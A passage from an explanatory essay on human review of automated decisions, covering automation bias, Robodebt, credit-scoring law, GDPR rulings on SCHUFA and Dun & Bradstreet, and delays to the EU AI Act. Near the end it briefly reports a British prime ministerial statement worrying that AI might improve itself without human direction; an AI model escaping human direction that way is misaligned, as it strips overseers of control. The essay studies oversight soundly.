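The two analyses disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. This may be because they accepted more of its advice, as people did in the experiment with beer reviews, and not because they checked it better.

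### Judges, police and caseworkers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined what governments expect of human reviewers, using 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that most research gives little reason to expect people to perform the role these documents give them.

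When police in London tried live facial recognition, they believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. In Detroit, officers arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, and the city's police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Detectives could still use such matches as leads if they then looked for other evidence, but they would have to expect nearly every lead to fail. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that automation bias has caused harm ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

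American judges, by contrast, often overrule a formula's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Many courts use these formulas to estimate the risk of release. Green treats the overrides as harmful because they put more people in jail. A judge might answer that the formula leaves out things a court has to weigh, and that caution is a choice about values, not a mistake. That answer is harder to accept when judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which Green finds they often do.

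Green also mentions a better outcome in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a program to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the program's errors. This may be because they also had the caller's account of what was happening in the home, whereas a detective who looks only at a computer's match has nothing to compare it with.

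Green's second complaint is that a promise of human review makes people less careful about which programs they adopt. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence. If the score is allowed to change sentences, the court needed to know whether it was any good, and the judge's discretion doesn't establish that.

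Human review can also direct blame at the wrong person. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief and the companies that had supplied the system blamed the investigators. The investigators had done a poor job, but they hadn't chosen the system. Winograd feared that no one would be responsible for the result of an expert system. In Detroit, the investigators were held responsible, though they had the least say in how the system worked.

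### Robodebt

A government that concluded from this that reviewers are useless might remove them. Australia tried something close to that in the second half of the 2010s with a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which was meant to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings.

The tax office had records of what each person had earned in a year, and the welfare agency had records of what the person had reported every fortnight while claiming benefits. Before Robodebt, when the two didn't seem to match, staff looked into the difference, for instance by asking employers when the person had worked. Under Robodebt, a computer divided the annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the average with what the person had reported. The agency then left it to the person to prove the average wrong.

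For example, a woman could earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income. The computer divides A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000. She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, although her reports and the tax office's total were both correct.

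The average is right only for people who earn the same amount all year, and the earnings of people who claim benefits for part of a year very often vary. An official with the woman's payslips would have seen the mistake at once. She might have to find payslips several years old, from an employer that had since closed, to prove the mistake herself. In 2019, the government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way.

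Human review would do far more good here than in the earlier example. Suppose 3,000 of every 10,000 such debts are wrong. The same mediocre reviewer, who catches 30 percent of mistakes and overturns 1 percent of correct decisions, would remove 900 errors and add 70. If the reviewer also had people's payslips, they would catch nearly all the errors. Removing reviewers can make sense when a program is rarely wrong, but the Australian government removed them from a calculation that was bound to be wrong for anyone with irregular work.

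The old procedure was better because somebody found out when the person had worked. Putting the officials back and showing them the averages would not have been enough, because an official who saw only "A$1,000 a fortnight" beside "nothing reported" would probably have confirmed the debt.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to do more than agree, and the organisation can often provide it by deciding what happens until the review is finished. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut itself down automatically if that is cheap and simple, so that people can look for the fault without hurrying. If a failure is too fast for anyone to deal with, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. This approach addresses Wiener's point about speed better than a promise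 that someone will be watching. In a welfare office, the equivalent of a shutdown is to keep paying the benefit, and demand no money back, until somebody has checked the decision.

The evidence is most consistent for giving reviewers independent information. Satellites and payslips both let people recognise a mistake that they couldn't have found by studying the computer's output. A reviewer's own first opinion can partly serve the same purpose. Green cites studies in which people made better use of a program's advice when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. This takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole job, which is another reason to send reviewers only the doubtful cases.

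Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision without getting into trouble for slowing things down. Moor was right that people can have too much of this power, as when a passenger grabs the wheel of a car that drives better than they do. Some agencies require staff to explain an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This might discourage overrides based on a vague feeling, but it might also lead tired staff to agree with the computer to avoid the paperwork. Green lists this requirement among the practices researchers still need to test.

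Reviewers can't learn which of their overrides were mistakes without feedback, and often they get it for only one kind of mistake. A loan officer who overrules a refusal will find out if the borrower doesn't repay, but one who overrules an approval never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. An organisation can partly fix this by slipping old files with known answers into the reviewer's work. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer failures that operators see, because they would stop trusting the system. In an office, that distrust could lead reviewers to overturn more correct decisions, and when a program is rarely wrong, these bad overrides soon outnumber the mistakes reviewers catch. The planted files should therefore include plenty that the program got right.

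Green would make agencies do this kind of testing before they adopt a program. Under what he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify the program in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval before using either the program or the reviewers. This would be slow, but the agency can get the basic evidence from old cases whose right answers it has since found out. It can use them to estimate how often the program is wrong, how many of those mistakes its reviewers correct, and how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

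## How the early demands became law

Green wanted agencies to test a program and its reviewers before using either. Legislators have mostly chosen the cheaper approach of giving people rights after the decision. They began acting on the demand for transparency in 1970 and on the demand for a human in the loop a few years later. Weizenbaum's demand that computers never make certain decisions had almost no effect on legislation, although France adopted a similar rule for its courts.

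### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the first of these laws covered credit. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refuses an application because of a credit bureau's report must tell the applicant so and name the bureau. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress amended it in 1976 to let refused applicants also get the specific reasons for the refusal. The Federal Reserve's detailed rules did not let lenders give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason.

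A score is only a sum, so lenders needed a way to derive reasons from it. One method the Federal Reserve accepted is to compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average applicant's points and report the largest shortfalls. In the earlier example, the borrower's file shows three late payments, two of which belong to somebody with the same name. The lender might require 100 points and subtract 15 for each late payment.

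| Fact | Her points | Average applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Income | 35 | 30 | none |
| Total | 90 | 125 | |

The lender refuses her, citing her payment record and her short time in the job, so she knows where to look. Because the lender also has to name the bureau, she can ask what the bureau has on her and dispute the two payments. But she doesn't learn from the notice that she would have had 120 points and got the loan without those payments. Neither law entitles her to have a person look at her application. A lender could make every refusal by computer as long as it gave its reasons and did not discriminate.

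The critics do not seem to have influenced these laws. Congress was worried about errors and secrecy in credit files, and then about banks that would not lend to women on the same terms as men. Weizenbaum's book came out in 1976, and Winograd made his case against expert systems in the 1980s.

### Weizenbaum's committee

Weizenbaum took part in one official inquiry. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare asked a committee how computerised records might harm people. The committee's report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), lists him among the 25 members, along with two state legislators, a trade unionist and a savings bank executive. They heard more than 100 witnesses and reported jointly, so his membership doesn't show what he contributed. In one passage they play down the danger that Wiener had described, saying they saw no evidence that anyone could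 build a computer that would take control of things outside its programming.

The members worried that record systems could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the systems. Their example was the National Driver Register, a federal list of people who had lost their driving licences. States found it cheaper to check every application against the list than to pick out the suspicious ones. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff reduced these to about 500 probable matches, roughly a quarter of which were wrong. As a result, about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. Australia placed a similar burden on welfare claimants more than forty years later.

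The committee proposed a code with five principles. Nobody should keep a secret record system. People should be able to find out what is in their records and how an organisation uses them, correct them, and stop an organisation from using their data for a new purpose without their consent. Organisations should make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use. The code would also have required each organisation to name one person "immediately responsible for the system". This partly answers Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint that nobody was responsible for what the machine produced, whether or not he suggested it.

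None of these safeguards gave anyone a right to a human decision. The committee came closest when it discussed "statistical stereotyping", in which an organisation treats a person as a risk because of the group they belong to. It thought people could in theory avoid the harm if they could learn of the label and contest it. But an individual, it said, might have great difficulty winning that argument against an organisation with a stake in predicting its clients' behaviour.

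Congress wrote many of these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. The committee had advised against creating a federal body to license every computer system that held personal data, because it doubted the need and expected licensing to be complicated and costly.

### France restricts the decision itself

France went further than the United States, both in setting up a national regulator and in its rules on automated decisions. The immediate cause was fear of surveillance rather than concern about what programs failed to understand. In 1974 Le Monde revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link official files through a single identification number. After the uproar and an official inquiry, parliament passed a general law on computers and personal data, Law 78-17 of 6 January 1978 (CNIL, 1980). The law created the regulator, CNIL.

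The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two rules on automated assessments of people:

1. Article 2 covers decisions that involve judging human behaviour. A court may not base such a decision on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Officials and private companies may not make it their only basis.
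2. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and the reasoning used in automated processing when somebody relies on the results against them.

The rule for everyone else differs from the rule for courts by one word, "only", which let a lender use a score as long as something else also counted. A judge could not base a sentence on a score even in part. The Wisconsin court that let judges consult the COMPAS risk score, provided they kept their own discretion, took the approach that France allowed lenders and denied judges. The French rule for courts is the nearest that any of these laws came to Weizenbaum's view that judging is not a job for computers. He had published that view less than two years earlier, but the text of the law includes no reasons for the rule, so it would be a guess to say that he influenced it.

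The law also dealt with the problem the Driver Register had created. If somebody disputed an entry in their file, the organisation had to prove the entry was correct, unless that person had supplied the information or agreed to its being supplied. The borrower whose file listed two of somebody else's late payments would not have had to prove that they weren't hers.

The ban for courts is still in French law. When France adapted its law to new European rules, Joissains (2018), in *Amendement N° COM-60*, proposed on behalf of a Senate committee barring court decisions based on profiling. In the National Assembly, Forteza (2018), in *Amendement N° CL104*, kept wording close to the original for the part of the law she was amending. Committees adopted both amendments.

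### "Solely"

In 1995 the European Community adopted a directive on data protection, which each member country had to write into its own law. Its Article 15 resembles the French rule for officials and companies. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate, for instance, their work, creditworthiness or conduct. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as a chance for people to give their point of view. Article 12 let people learn the logic behind such decisions. The directive did not include the stricter French rule for courts.

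In explaining its 1992 draft, the European Commission worried that the output of sophisticated software, "even expert systems", would look so objective that decision-makers would give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. Winograd had made nearly the same complaint about offices that would use the knowledge base to avoid responsibility. Expert systems were so widely discussed by then that the Commission could easily have reached this view without him, and I know of no evidence that it had read him.

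The Commission was worried about people deferring to computers, but Article 15 applied only when no person was involved in the decision. An agency could therefore avoid the article by having an official approve every recommendation without reading it, which was the danger the Commission had described.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the European Union since May 2018, kept the word "solely" from the old directive. Under Article 22, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may not rest solely on automated processing unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic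 involved". Two court cases settled much of what these rules meant for a refused loan.

### When a score is a decision

A lender turned down a woman after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the details, it gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores. It refused to say which facts it had used and how much each had counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

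The lender had made the decision but couldn't explain her score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, said the decision wasn't its own. This was almost exactly Winograd's complaint about expert systems, that the result belongs to no one.

On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers a loan if their score was low. SCHUFA's scoring could therefore fall under Article 22, in which case SCHUFA would need one of the article's exceptions to justify it. The EU court left the German court to decide whether German law provided one. The German court had already expressed serious doubts that the relevant provision was compatible with EU law.

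The ruling makes it harder to get around the rule with a token reviewer, but it sets no threshold for "strongly". If a bureau sends our borrower's score of 90 to a lender that refuses 98 percent of people below 100, the situation looks like the German case. If the lender instead refuses 60 percent of them, after its staff have asked about their rent and savings, the score is probably only one piece of evidence. A court would need the lender's records to tell which situation applied, and a refused applicant doesn't have them.

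### What an explanation must contain

In the other case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the dispute went to the EU Court of Justice.

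The Court decided on 27 February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The agency might satisfy the rule by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, but sending her the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

For our borrower, such an explanation could be short. She had 90 points and needed 100, and with one late payment on file instead of three she would have had 120. This is more useful than the American notice because it shows that correcting the two wrong entries would be enough. The words "actually applied" also rule out the kind of explanation that Swartout warned against, which may not describe what the program does.

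The Court also dealt with trade secrets. An agency that claims secrecy has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the customer's and decides how much she can see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that a country may not settle the matter in advance like that. (Whether such explanations help people find mistakes is a separate question, on which the experiments were discouraging.)

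### The AI Act's moving dates

Both cases concerned a person's rights against an organisation that holds their data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Under Article 14, a company must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and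 border authorities. Under that rule, the Detroit police would have needed more than a computer's match, although two people could both make a mistake if they relied on the same bad photograph.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be made solely by the AI system, so a lender could not avoid giving an explanation by having a clerk approve the refusal.

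In December 2026, however, almost none of this helps our borrower. In July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses that now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR rights on automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
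| AI Act, Article 14, for uses such as credit scoring | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

The omnibus did not change the date of Article 86 (the last row), which is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But Article 86 covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the omnibus postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The amended law also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed chapter takes effect, unless the design later changes significantly. A refused loan applicant could argue that the list of high-risk uses is already clear enough, but the lender would probably have the stronger case until December 2027.

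The exemption could also last much longer than the delay. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 may be able to use it for years without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities have to bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030, but the law sets no such deadline for private lenders. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep old systems, even though scoring formulas become less accurate as the population changes. Its effect will depend largely on whether fitting new weights to recent loans counts as a significant change of design.

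The EU delayed the rules largely because it wasn't ready to apply them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They had published one standard by October 2026. The omnibus also weakened companies' existing duty to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, and now requires them to take measures to support that knowledge without guaranteeing any particular level.

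### Britain loosens one rule and proposes another

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to change the part on automated decisions. The old rule banned significant decisions made solely by computer unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The stricter approach remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

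This has a limited effect on our borrower. A British lender could often rely on the exception for contracts before, and then owed her much the same safeguards, but it no longer has to show that automating the decision was necessary. The change probably matters more to organisations that have no contract with the people they assess.

In a statement on 30 November 2026 entitled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the office of the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham was worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a British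 law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September.

Allowing more automated loan decisions can be consistent with asking the world to keep humans in control, because a lender's formula can't redesign itself and a rejected applicant can go to another bank. But "human control" could mean anything from a person approving each action to a government being able to shut down a laboratory. The compact will need to specify which, since the word "solely" caused thirty years of trouble in a much narrower rule.

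### Too narrow, or too heavy

People who think these rights are too narrow can point to how much a person has to do to use them, a problem the HEW committee had already seen in 1973. Our borrower must realise that a computer was involved, ask for an explanation, understand it and complain, perhaps as far as the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Austrian customer did this over a €10 phone contract, but very few people would.

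The rights also cover one decision at a time, so they are little help against a formula that is unfair to everyone in the borrower's street. Most of them govern how an organisation uses a score and leave open whether the score should exist. The AI Act deals with systems before they go wrong, but only if they count as AI. A points table that people wrote by hand may fall outside the Act, though the GDPR would still cover the refusal.

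The opposite complaint is that the rules make useful systems expensive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. The European Union acknowledged in the omnibus that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected", though it blamed late standards and slow national authorities rather than the duties themselves. The rules may also make decisions less accurate. Formulas often do at least as well as the people they replace, so requiring a person in every decision may lead to more wrong refusals as well as higher costs.

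That last objection is strong against compulsory review of every decision, but much weaker against review on request. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. If only 2 percent of those refused ask for a review, the work takes 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job. The people who ask are also more likely to have information the formula lacked, such as proof that a late payment was somebody else's, and reviewers tend to improve on a formula when they have new information.

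Review on request doesn't help people who never ask, and they may well be the ones with the least time or confidence. Regulators could reach some of them by examining a sample of uncontested refusals. If the bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, it has probably mixed up others too. An inspector who finds one such file can order the bureau to look for the rest.
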